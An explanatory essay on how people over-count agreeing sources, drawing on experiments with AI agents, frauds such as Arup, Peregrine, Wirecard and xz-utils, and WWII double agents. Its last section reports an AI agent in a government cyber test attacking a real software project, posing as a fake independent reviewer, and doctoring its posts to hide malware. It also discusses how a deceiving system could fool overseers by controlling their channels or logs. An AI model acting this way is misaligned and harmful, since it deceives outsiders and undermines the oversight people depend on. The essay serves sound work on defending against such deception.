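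Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, gave people paid estimation tasks with similarly overlapping information. They summarised each person's answers with a number, χ, that is 0 for someone who corrects fully for the overlap and 1 for someone who ignores it. The median χ was 0.68 among the 47 participants who received overlapping reports and 0.05 among the 47 who received independent reports. In the example above, a χ of 0.68 would mean an answer of about 14.

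Larger rewards barely reduced the bias. When Enke and Zimmermann raised the stakes so that participants with overlapping reports earned about €19 on average instead of €10, the median was still 0.65. Simplifying the task had a much bigger effect, bringing the median down to 0.00, though individuals still varied widely. The size of the bias also depended on the set-up, with a median of 0.39 in a separate robustness experiment.

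According to *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, most participants had the skills to reach the right answer but approached the problem in the wrong way once it became moderately complex. Drawing their attention to the overlap and to the original information greatly changed what they believed. This fits the bear experiment, where the shared source was simple enough for people to see what followed from it.

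### When the agreeing sources are AI agents

Several AI agents can run on one model, so counting them is a poor way to judge how much independent evidence they provide. Researchers have recently begun to test whether people recognize this. They might, since anyone can open three chat windows with the same model.

Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The researchers wrote the arguments in advance and used the same set in every condition. Either a single agent presented all of them or several agents took turns, much as in Harkins and Petty's experiment. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other.

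People who talked to three agents that disagreed with them moved towards the agents' view by about half a point on a six-point scale, while people who talked to one such agent moved slightly away. Five agents had no more effect than three, and some people who talked to five reacted against them. Participants facing several agents reported more pressure to fit in with the group, which is different from treating its agreement as evidence. The study had about 30 people per condition and found a clear difference on only one of the two topics, so it shows that such an effect is possible but gives a poor estimate of its size.

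Questions with right answers are a better guide to how agreement affects an overseer. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked people to predict a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again. Across two studies, 348 participants made a first guess, read predictions and explanations from AI advisers, and then decided. Every adviser was right in exactly 70% of the test cases.

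People made more accurate decisions with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. If the advisers had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%, but they had all learned from the same 500 cases and probably shared some errors. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement left people confused. Making the advisers seem more human did not, on average, increase conformity.

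The order in which agreement appears also matters. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss questions with three AI agents over four rounds, and asked for their opinion and confidence each time. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. The third condition began the same way as the second, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

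On factual questions, the united majority produced the fastest and largest changes of opinion and quickly raised confidence. A lone dissenter produced the smallest and slowest changes. When the agents came to agree one by one, people's confidence rose later but ended higher than it did with a lone dissenter. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when the information has not changed. On questions of value, differences between the conditions were smaller and less consistent.

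Some participants dismissed supportive agents as "yes-men" and regarded the dissenter as more independent. When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordination and held more firmly to their own view. Some also became suspicious when agents changed sides without explanation. This suggests that crude attempts to stage agreement won't always work, but a deceiver could vary the wording and give a plausible reason for each change of mind.

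A staged change of mind can be persuasive. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) recruited 480 people in Japan for a conversation with an AI agent that encouraged healthier eating. In some conditions, a second agent took part as another person to be persuaded. It first raised doubts and counter-arguments, then agreed in the third of five turns, as the researchers had instructed.

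People changed their attitudes more when they had watched the second agent being persuaded, especially if they had chatted with it beforehand, and their acceptance rose at the moment it agreed. They changed their attitudes less when the second agent remained unconvinced. Healthy eating is easy to favour, so we can infer little from the experiment about how people would respond to a false claim. But in the software example, an AI checker that objected to the update, received an answer and withdrew its objection would look more thorough than one that approved the update immediately. If one deceiver controlled both sides of that exchange, the objection would add nothing to the evidence.

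People may be wary of AI agents at first and still end up following them. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired people and AI agents at random over 40 rounds to describe an abstract shape. After each round, partners saw each other's descriptions and a score for their similarity. People initially resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, but gave way as the agents' descriptions came to dominate the group. When AI agents made up a third of a group, they contributed 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary, although these mixed groups agreed less closely than all-human groups.

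The agents' descriptions were already more alike than the people's before anyone had interacted, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the agents' shared training. A newcomer might easily have mistaken this similarity for agreement reached through discussion. But naming a shape is a matter of convention, and people have good reason to adopt whatever name others use. They might be slower to accept a factual claim.

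### What carries over to trained overseers

None of these experiments tested auditors, intelligence analysts or security engineers at work. In the study by Madsen and colleagues, members of the public played the fire investigators. Participants mostly judged unfamiliar claims, with little at stake, and could not ask for the original data or telephone the expert. Professionals can do both, and their procedures may require it. The experiments therefore don't show how large these effects would be in professional oversight.

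The cause of the error is more likely to carry over to AI oversight. Participants often knew that reports shared a source and still gave them too much weight, so telling overseers about the danger may not be enough. Higher pay did little for accuracy either, although a few extra euros are a weaker incentive than professional responsibility. Simplifying the problem helped most. An overseer's screen could do this by grouping reports by origin, so that a test result quoted in three other places appears as one result instead of four. Lee and Lee similarly propose showing whether agents share tools, memory or information sources, and marking evidence that several agents have reused. These labels would have to come from records that the monitored system cannot edit, or a deceiver could forge them along with the reports.

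The way an overseer phrases a question may matter too. "Is this update safe?" resembles the question about Japan's economy, because each source appears to contribute a judgment of its own. "Who ran the monitoring code after the change, and what did they see?" is more like the question about the bear. If all four reports came from one test run, this second question makes it obvious that there was only one observation. Nobody has tested this on overseers, but it would be easy to try.

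The experiments may understate the problem in some respects. Song and colleagues told participants they would be talking to AI agents, whereas an overseer who believes that one confirmation came from a human colleague has less reason to suspect a common author. The agents in these studies also ran on models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose repetitive replies sometimes gave them away. Current models write more convincingly.

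People also use agreement to judge sources. In six experiments with 1,197 British participants, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) found that people judge informants who agree to be more accurate and competent. Their simulations show that this inference is usually reasonable if the informants are independent and unbiased. If a deceiver controls three of four channels, an overseer who makes the same inference will see those three as competent and the honest fourth as unreliable.

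In the fire investigation, participants found an investigator less credible after he contradicted Eric, and the effect was generally larger if he had not read Eric's report. An overseer who reacted the same way would most heavily discount an objection from the fourth channel, the one the deceiver had failed to reach. Requiring somebody to investigate any objection before the update goes ahead would make the decision depend less on that reaction.

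## How fraudsters and wartime deceivers faked independent confirmation

The experiments did not show how people respond to forged agreement at work. Fraud cases partly do, because their victims included auditors, regulators and an experienced software developer, all of whom had some reason to check. In each case below, one deceiver or group was behind most or all of the confirmations, though in the xz-utils case this is inferred.

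| Case | What seemed to confirm the falsehood | What the deceiver controlled | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, 2024 | An email, a video call with several colleagues, instant messages | Every one of these contacts | The employee asked head office |
| Peregrine, 2012 | Bank statements, signed bank confirmations, audited accounts | The statements, and the address to which people wrote to the bank | Regulators reached the bank by another route |
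| Wirecard, 2020 | Certificates from a trustee and two banks | The certificates, allegedly with help inside a bank | The banks answered the auditor directly |
| xz-utils, 2024 | Complaints from several users, a long record of good work | Probably all the accounts involved | An engineer investigated slow logins |

### Arup: a call arranged by the suspicious email

In mid-January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received an email about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. He suspected phishing, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), but put his doubts aside after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

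Everyone else on the call was fake. The fraudsters had made the figures from YouTube video and audio of the real people, police told Hong Kong Free Press. The Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake* adds that the video was recorded in advance, so nobody on the screen could respond to the employee. After giving the instructions, the fraudster made an excuse to end the meeting and continued by instant message. The South China Morning Post reported that the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week. The transfers totalled HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office, according to *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024).

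The employee treated the call as a check on the email, but the email had invited him to the call, so anyone who had faked the email would also have chosen what he saw on the call. Still, his reasoning was not foolish by the standards of the time. Kong reports in *‘Everyone looked real’* that, according to police, fraudsters in earlier cases had used one-to-one video calls. Until somebody could fake a whole meeting, several familiar faces were strong evidence, and the employee had no way of knowing that this had changed.

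Arup said that the fraudsters had not compromised any of its internal systems. Head office would have answered honestly on any day of that week, so the fraud worked only as long as the employee did not ask. The secrecy of the supposed transaction gave him a reason not to. A deceiver therefore needs to control only the channels that its target consults, which can be fewer than the channels available.

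Hong Kong police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, to test the caller through conversation, and to verify payment requests by telephone. A recorded video would have failed either of the first two tests. Those tests depend on the limits of the fraudster's software, but calling a number the employee already had does not.

The Singapore Police Force reported a similar fraud, in which a finance director joined a video call in March 2025 with a fake chief executive and other fake colleagues, then transferred about US$499,000. When the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million, the director became suspicious and contacted the company's bank. As in the previous case, the fraud ended when the victim contacted someone the fraudsters had not introduced. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the transferred money.

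### Peregrine: one post office box

The Arup fraud had to last a week, but Russell Wasendorf kept his going for many years at Peregrine Financial Group, an Iowa brokerage that held customers' money for futures trading. He stole from the customers and reported that their money was safe in an account at U.S. Bank.

The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's own regulator, examined Peregrine's records and wrote to the bank to confirm the balance. NFA president Daniel Roth told the US Senate that the forgeries included bank statements, bank confirmations, printouts of online balances, cashier's checks, deposit tickets and receipts (Roth, 2012, *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*).

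Wasendorf received all the bank's statements himself. *Peregrine Financial Group* (Peterson, 2014) explains that Wasendorf altered the figures on a computer and replaced the bank's return address with a post office box he had rented. He then passed the altered statements to the regulators and to his own accounting department, which knew nothing about the fraud. The department's ledgers matched the statements because the accountants had copied the false figures from them.

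The regulators took the bank's address from the forged documents. When they wrote to the bank, Wasendorf collected the letter and mailed back a forged reply. The address was a post office box, which didn't look odd because, according to Roth, banks commonly used them for such requests. Fox Business' *Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds* cites a person involved in the matter who said that the box wasn't in Wasendorf's name or the bank's, so it didn't lead directly to him.

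Peregrine's outside auditor wrote to the same box. Under auditing rules, auditors are supposed to keep control of such requests, but the federal regulator, the CFTC (2013), found that this auditor had let Peregrine's staff prepare the form and the envelope. Wasendorf forged a bank employee's signature on the reply. He had therefore answered both the NFA's check and the auditor's separate one.

The NFA did receive the true balance once. According to the CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), a banker completed the NFA's form in May 2011 with the correct figure, $7.1 million, and returned it. She also gave a copy to Wasendorf, who changed the balance to $218,650,550 and sent that version to the NFA. These are allegations from a lawsuit against the bank, but RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* quotes a newspaper report from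 the week of the collapse that gives a similar account. In that report, a forged fax arrived a few days after the true reply, and it was unclear whether the NFA had followed up on the discrepancy.

The fraud continued for more than a year after that, even though an honest channel had reported a balance about $211 million lower than the forged one. The forged reply may have looked like a correction, because it arrived later and matched everything else in the file. Wasendorf could produce it only because the banker told him what she had sent.

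In June 2012 the NFA began another examination and moved its bank confirmations to an electronic system, which needed Wasendorf's authorisation. Fox (2012), in a presentation for the company that supplied the system, claimed that Wasendorf resisted for months. Roth testified that the NFA had sent the authorisation request only a week before Wasendorf signed it on Sunday 8 July, which suggests a shorter delay. The next day Wasendorf attempted suicide and left a confession. The NFA told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and put the manager on a conference call. The manager said that the account held about $5 million, whereas Peregrine had reported more than $190 million.

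The electronic system mattered because it let the NFA contact the bank without going through the post office box. The NFA could have done so earlier by looking up the branch's telephone number, although the CFTC alleges that the bank had agreed to discuss the account only with Wasendorf and his assistant.

### Wirecard: bogus certificates from real banks

Wasendorf pretended to be a bank. The false confirmations for Wirecard, a German payments company, came in the names of banks where it had never been a customer, and investigators say that someone inside one of those banks helped.

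Wirecard reported that a trustee held €1.9 billion for it in Asian bank accounts, about a quarter of its balance sheet. Its auditor, EY, received confirmations of the balances. In October 2019, after newspaper allegations that much of Wirecard's business was fictitious, its supervisory board hired another firm, KPMG, to investigate.

These checks relied heavily on documents from Wirecard and its partners. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) states that investigators had not received account statements and bank confirmations for the trust accounts for 2016 to 2018. For at least two of those years, Wirecard had no database of its own for the transactions, and KPMG needed Wirecard's business partners to cooperate. The partners had not cooperated, though two had recently said they would.

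KPMG could not confirm the balances, but Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) stated that the investigation had found no incriminating evidence of balance-sheet forgery. An investor who read only the announcement could have counted KPMG as another source in Wirecard's favour. An overseer can make the same mistake when an AI checker reports "no problems found" after failing to open half the files.

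Some of the evidence that did reach the investigators was false. Wirecard's former head of accounting admitted forging documents about a €50 million payment that had supposedly come from one of the trust accounts, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). Police found evidence that both KPMG and EY had received the forged documents. The accountant denied any part in the wider fraud.

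In June 2020 Wirecard's auditor, EY, asked the Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI) about a certificate in the bank's name. BPI replied that it was "bogus", according to the bank's president, quoted in the Inquirer's *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims*. The other bank, BDO, said Wirecard was "not even a depositor" (Fortune, 2020). On 18 June, Wirecard acknowledged in *Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed* (2020) that there were signs somebody had given EY "spurious balance confirmations". Four days later the company conceded that the money listed in those confirmations probably did not exist, and it was insolvent before the end of the month.

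Philippine investigators later said that a BPI branch employee had admitted taking 10 million pesos to issue bogus certificates, according to Inquirer's *Ex-DOTr exec, others face raps in Wirecard scam*. If so, checking that a certificate came from a real employee at a real branch would not have exposed the fraud. BPI's head office still gave the right answer because it could consult its own records and the bribed employee did not control its reply. The branch employee and head office were therefore separate channels for checking the certificates, even though both belonged to the same bank.

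Somebody also falsified Philippine immigration records to show that Wirecard's former second-in-command, Jan Marsalek, had passed through the country in June. Euromoney's *Wirecard* reports that the justice department used airline manifests and video footage to disprove the immigration records. Whoever falsified them had not altered the records that other organisations kept.

### xz-utils: pressure from several directions

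In the three financial frauds, the faked confirmation supported false statements about money or about who was giving an order. In the xz-utils case, it targeted a software developer's judgment about whom to trust. No source establishes who was responsible for that case, so it needs more caution than the others.

xz-utils is a free set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In 2022 Lasse Collin maintained it more or less alone, without pay. An account in the name of Jia Tan had been sending him useful changes since late 2021. From April 2022, other accounts began to complain on the project's mailing list. "Jigar Kumar" grumbled that nobody was accepting the changes and wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. "Dennis Ens" suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that this was an unpaid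 hobby project. By the end of June he was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

Jia Tan gradually took over the project's releases. The versions published in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected computers through the standard remote login program.

People could inspect the project's source code, and automated tools tested it. But the malicious program was hidden in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the download packages but not the public code repository, so a reviewer who read only the repository would have missed it. In July 2023, Jia Tan had also got an outside testing service to switch off a feature that the backdoor later used.

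Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the performance of other software when he noticed that failed logins were using a surprising amount of processing power. Login attempts were taking about 0.8 seconds, up from about 0.3, and he traced the delay to xz-utils. Jia Tan had prepared for code reviewers and testing tools, but not for someone timing an unrelated program. Freund published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the backdoor had reached most stable versions of Linux.

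The claim that one actor ran all the accounts rests on circumstantial evidence. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) treats Kumar and Ens as apparent fakes. They had almost no presence elsewhere online, they turned up when pressure on Collin would help Jia Tan, and they disappeared once Jia Tan had the role. Several people working together would have left the same evidence. Some of the complaints may also have been genuine, since users of free software do complain about slow maintainers. If one person or team wrote them all, Collin mistook one party with an interest in the outcome for a contributor and several impatient users.

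Some of the claims used to pressure Collin were also true. He was short of time, and Jia Tan had done useful work. An overseer who checked those claims would have found them correct, but Collin couldn't easily check whether the people making them were connected to one another. The maintainer whom an AI agent pressured through invented people in July 2026 faced the same problem.

### Jones's dilemma

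Military planners call the difficulty these deceivers faced Jones's dilemma, after R. V. Jones, who led British scientific intelligence in the Second World War. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on deception, *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, lists it among eleven maxims. Deception generally becomes harder the more sources the target has that could confirm the real situation. But the more of those sources the deceiver manipulates, the more likely the target is to believe the deception.

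When a deceiver has to win over each channel separately, its chance of controlling all of them is the product of its chances for each. If it has an 80% chance of controlling any one channel, it has a 41% chance of controlling four (0.8⁴) and an 11% chance of controlling ten. An overseer who requires all the channels to agree can therefore make deception much harder by adding more channels.

Wasendorf avoided this multiplication. His post office box let him control the replies to both the NFA and the auditor, and his control of the incoming statements let him control the firm's own ledgers. If one point of control gives access to four channels, the deceiver's chance of controlling all four is 80% again. A fifth channel that depends on the same point is no harder for the deceiver to control, and it makes the deception more convincing to anyone who counts channels. An overseer applying the first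 half of the dilemma should therefore count only the channels that a deceiver would have to capture separately.

The second half describes how targets usually behave. A careful target who considered that one deceiver might control every channel would learn almost nothing from a tenth report that agreed with the first nine.

Planners also try to choose channels that the target won't associate with the deceiver. Wirtz, in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, notes that deception often works better when the information seems incidental to the occasion on which someone shares it. Diplomats, academics and business travellers make convincing carriers because they appear to have come across the information by accident. The American manual similarly advises that a target is more likely to accept material its own intelligence services had to work for. Peregrine's regulators had likewise written to the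 bank on their own initiative, so the reply looked like their own discovery.

### The double agents

For most of the Second World War, Britain's security service, MI5, captured German spies or accepted them as volunteers, then had many of them keep reporting to Germany under its direction. A committee chaired by the historian J. C. Masterman decided what they could send. In *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972), Masterman wrote that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

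German intelligence saw these agents as separate people with separate jobs, contacts and personalities. The most successful, a Spaniard named Juan Pujol (codenamed Garbo), also invented more than two dozen sub-agents. His German handlers in Madrid thought they were receiving reports from a network, but Pujol and his MI5 case officer wrote all of them.

The two men also supplied corroboration for the network. When one of the invented agents should have seen a naval force assembling near Liverpool, they reported that he had fallen ill and later that he had died. They placed a death notice for the Germans to find in a local newspaper, which would normally be a good check on a spy's story, and the Germans agreed to support his widow.

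Much of what the agents sent was true. Like the patient deceiver Sobel modelled, the committee released accurate information that was harmless or would arrive too late to be useful, so that the Germans would believe the agents when it mattered. A German officer who reviewed the agents' past accuracy before the Normandy landings would have found a good record.

The most important use came in 1944, when the Allies wanted German commanders to expect the main invasion near Calais and to treat the Normandy landings as a diversion. Double agents reported a large, fictitious army group in south-east England. Radio operators sent the traffic such a force would produce, and dummy landing craft lay in harbours. On 9 June, three days after the landings, Garbo, one of the double agents, sent a long message arguing that the real attack was still to come. It reached Hitler's headquarters, where an intelligence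 officer noted that it confirmed the view already held there.

That note makes it harder to say how much the message achieved. German commanders had their own reasons to expect an attack near Calais, and kept strong forces there for weeks. The message only had to strengthen an existing belief, which is easier than changing one, according to the American manual's first maxim. Collin's case was similar, as he already knew he was overstretched.

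Some channels remained outside British control. German aircraft could have photographed the places where the army group was supposed to be, though Allied fighters let few of them through. A man in Lisbon, whom the British codenamed Ostro, sold the Germans reports from British agents he had invented. MI5 worried that one of his guesses might be right by chance and contradict its own story. The Germans might have caught the double agents by comparing their reports with better evidence, but the agents' German handlers had little incentive to try, since an officer's standing depended on the quality of his spies.

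Inventing sources also removes one of the main ways conspiracies fail, because an invented source can't betray anyone. Lily Sergeyev, a real agent codenamed Treasure, had arranged a secret signal with her German handler that would reveal she was under British control. She kept this from MI5 until shortly before the invasion, and admitted that she had considered using it. Garbo's imaginary agents posed no such risk to him. Similarly, in the frauds, a bank employee could confess to selling certificates, but "Jigar Kumar", if he was invented, could not confess to anything.

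### How the deceivers knew that they were believed

A deceiver who cannot see how the target reacts does not know which parts of the story need fixing. The American manual recommends deciding in advance how to find out whether the target saw the evidence, what it concluded, and what it then did.

British codebreakers at Bletchley Park gave MI5 an unusually good view of German intelligence. From December 1940 they could read messages that German intelligence stations sent each other in hand ciphers, and a year later also those enciphered on the stations' Enigma machines. When Garbo's handlers in Madrid forwarded his reports to Berlin, the British could see what the handlers passed on and sometimes what they thought of the reports. The questions the Germans sent their agents also showed what German intelligence did not know.

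Before Garbo reached Britain, he was sending the Germans invented reports from Lisbon while claiming to be in England. The British came to appreciate his work when intercepted messages showed the German navy preparing to attack a convoy that did not exist. British intelligence realised that somebody was misleading the Germans very effectively.

The fraudsters had cruder sources of feedback. At Arup, they could tell from each transfer that the employee was still convinced. The banker told Wasendorf what the NFA had heard, in time for him to contradict it. If she had kept the form to herself, he might not have known that there was a discrepancy.

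A target can also use feedback against the deceiver. The American manual includes the option of pretending to believe an enemy's deception, so that the enemy keeps putting resources into it and misjudges what will happen next. In the software-update example, an overseer who found that one of the four confirmations was false could hide this from the system while examining the other three. If the system learns immediately which check failed, it can produce a better forgery for that channel, as Wasendorf did.

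### The frauds nobody found

We know about Arup, Peregrine, Wirecard and xz-utils because somebody exposed them, so these cases don't show that an honest channel usually exposes this kind of deception in the end. A fraud can't come to light through a channel that the deceiver fully controls, so almost every exposed fraud will have come to light through some other channel. We would see the same pattern even if most such frauds succeeded.

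Undetected frauds are probably more worrying for an overseer than these. A fraud is less likely to be detected if the deceiver controls every channel that anybody consults, so known cases tend to understate how complete that control can be.

Cases that failed early are missing too. If an employee receives an odd email and telephones head office straight away, the attempted fraud doesn't make the news or become a case study. The famous cases are also unusually large. The FBI's annual report on internet crime, published in April 2025, recorded 21,442 complaints about compromised or impersonated business email in 2024, with losses of $2.77 billion. The average loss per complaint was about $129,000, and Arup lost roughly 200 times as much. Most of those complaints probably did not involve several forged channels, so the total is little help in estimating how common this kind of deception is.

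*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. When the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny than other companies. The study used the extra frauds that came to light among those clients to estimate how many normally stay hidden. Even the closer scrutiny would have missed some, so the true detection rate may be lower. The estimate covers corporate fraud of all kinds, and frauds with forged corroboration may be harder to find than average.

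The exposed cases also went undetected for long periods. Wasendorf confessed that his forgeries had begun nearly 20 years earlier, according to InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges*. InvestmentNews' *Peregrine's fraud went undetected in two U.S. agency reviews* (2012) reports that the CFTC examined the firm in 2007 and 2008 without noticing the fraud. In 2008, someone listing sound brokerages could have included Peregrine and cited two federal reviews in support. Those years are direct evidence of how a successful deception looks to the people checking it, and its eventual exposure does not bias that evidence in the same way.

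The double-agent case avoids part of the problem, because the Germans never exposed the whole system. We know about it from the deceivers' own accounts and from captured German records. This sample is also biased, since governments publish their successes more readily than their failures, and the British had advantages that few deceivers could match. But the case shows that one organisation could control most of a capable opponent's sources for years, even while that opponent was actively looking for deception.

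The known cases can't give an overseer a value for *c*, the chance that an unsafe update comes with a deceiver who controls every channel, because nobody knows how many attempts failed unnoticed or how many succeeded. They are more useful for showing an overseer what to check. At Arup and Peregrine the victims used contact details that the deceiver had supplied, and at Wirecard the auditor learned the truth by asking the banks. An overseer can find out today whether any of its checks depend on an address, a link or an introduction that came from the system being checked.

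## When one AI system poses as several people

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. When a student warned that the code was dangerous, the agent answered him through two accounts that it presented as different people. The case resembles the campaign against the maintainer of xz-utils, but this time investigators have a record of what the agent did and much of its written reasoning, so nobody has to infer that one party ran the accounts.

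### The test

The agent was taking part in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that assesses advanced AI models. AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise: find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The models made 122 attempts on two versions of the network, including 43 by Mythos 5, a Claude model from Anthropic, and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI wanted to see the most the models could do, so it gave them open internet access and switched off their developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity.

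On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The institute stopped the tests within an hour and reviewed every run. In ten of them, an agent had acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A single agent took most of the actions as part of one long effort, though agents in separate runs also found and reused each other's accounts.

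### The invented reviewer

Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that the most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 searched the public internet for terms related to the exercise and, by coincidence, found a real network-scanning program called myNetwork. It wrongly concluded that a computer inside the exercise would install the program's next version, and that it could get into that computer by altering the program. The program's developer had no connection to AISI.

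myNetwork is on GitHub, a site where anyone can propose a change to a public project but the project's maintainer decides whether to accept it. Using an account called miraholt31, the agent proposed a bug fix with malicious code hidden in it. It also sent five file transfers to developers under invented names. Two carried malicious code, and the others urged the maintainer to accept the change. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them. The agent even prepared a confirmation for AI readers. Willison (2026) reproduces a figure from AISI's technical report that mentions a fake bot message, left for the next AI agent to find, saying that the change had approval and was waiting to go in.

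Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, came across the proposal while looking for projects to strengthen his CV. He warned on the project's page that the proposal contained malware. The agent, posting as miraholt31, replied that the change didn't download or execute anything. It then posted as Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, who said she had reviewed the code herself and found no malware.

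The agent planned for Brandt to comment a few minutes after miraholt31 "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to the summary of its reasoning that Willison reproduces. Then miraholt31 thanked Brandt for "the independent verification".

As the argument went on, the agent edited its earlier posts and its code history to make them look harmless. It claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing, and considered coming back under a new identity.

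### Why the attempt failed

The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons". A simple count of opinions would have favored the agent, since two users called the code safe and only one, Demir, called it malware. But Demir had run the code in an isolated environment built for handling suspicious software, so he could report what it did even if the agent later changed the code on GitHub. The agent briefly gained access to that environment but obtained no credentials from it.

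Even so, the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone", Demir told Reuters (Carrier Management, 2026). He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about the code, and it supported his suspicions. Like the Arup employee who finally contacted head office, he had chosen this check himself. The agent also came from Anthropic, but the Claude he consulted was a separate copy that had no part in the agent's task.

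If Demir's doubt had led him to withdraw his warning, the maintainer might have seen no objection at all. A deceiver can therefore silence an honest source by persuading it that it is wrong, without having to persuade the overseer that the source is unreliable. The experiments on agreement did not test this danger. The account is one person's recollection, but Demir had good evidence and two invented people still made him hesitate.

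Chance also helped. Demir was on the page because more than 20 companies had turned him down for internships that summer. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

### The abilities that the agent showed

Faking independent support takes several abilities, and Mythos 5 was much better at some than at others.

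| Ability | What the agent did | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Creating identities | Invented a contributor, a reviewer and several senders of messages | It created both GitHub accounts during the run, so neither had existed for two days |
| Keeping their stories consistent | Had both accounts describe the code as harmless | Its excuse about private testing conceded that the malicious code had been there |
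| Timing | Held back the second comment so that it would look unconnected | An unknown reviewer who arrives within minutes may look suspicious |
| Reacting to a challenge | Argued with Demir, brought in a supporter and altered the record | It could not undo a test that Demir had already run |
| Judging what the target can do for it | Researched the maintainers and wrote to them | The project had no connection with the exercise |

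The timing matters most for multi-channel deception. A system that has learned that praise helps a proposal might add a second favourable comment without any notion of independence. But this agent's reasoning referred directly to independence, which makes agreement persuasive, and the agent delayed the comment so that it would appear independent.

The agent may also have tailored its identities to the people it was trying to convince. Hyrax (2026) reports that the agent modelled some of these identities on real contributors and signed one message in Danish, apparently because it had identified the recipient as a Danish speaker.

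The agent never had to show that it could maintain an identity for months, as Jia Tan did, or speak as two people on a live call. Nobody questioned Brandt separately about what she had checked. The argument also took place in writing on a public page, so the agent could read every objection before deciding what each account should say.

The people the agent deceived were outsiders. The maintainer and Demir saw only the comments, while AISI could read the transcript in which the agent planned them. To mislead AISI in the same way, the agent would have had to keep the plan out of its written reasoning or control the logs. The incident is strong evidence that a current model can deceive strangers by faking agreement, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same to an overseer who records its work.

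### How much the test conditions explain

AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. It ran the models with open internet access and no cyber classifiers, a setup that ordinary customers cannot get. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt also wrongly ruled out the intended way into the simulated network. The agent therefore had reason to think the exercise had no permitted solution, and AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But agents in some runs went outside the exercise even with the correct instructions, so the error does not fully explain the behaviour.

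AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, nor had it told them which uses of the internet were prohibited. It had assumed that models trained to behave well would not need these instructions. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, finds the result easy to explain. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Manipulating people is a normal part of hacking, so her explanation accounts for the invented reviewer as well as the malicious code.

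In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, argues that similar behaviour in models from several developers suggests a problem that is hard to fix. He and Mitchell can both be right, because Mitchell explains where the agent got the idea, while Hobbhahn is concerned that its training did not stop it from acting on the idea against real people.

AISI has since tested how much a clear instruction helps. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises with no connection to the real internet. In ten scenarios where the model often misbehaved, it acted against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it still did so in 4 of 49 runs.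 Such a sentence might well have prevented the AISI incident, but it would not be reliable enough on its own.

### Did the agent think the people were real?

Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and often stated that they were part of the exercise. In August, AISI said the evidence about what the model believed was mixed. AISI and Anthropic both published closer studies on 23 October. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour a severe case of overreach and dishonesty. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, for a separate review.

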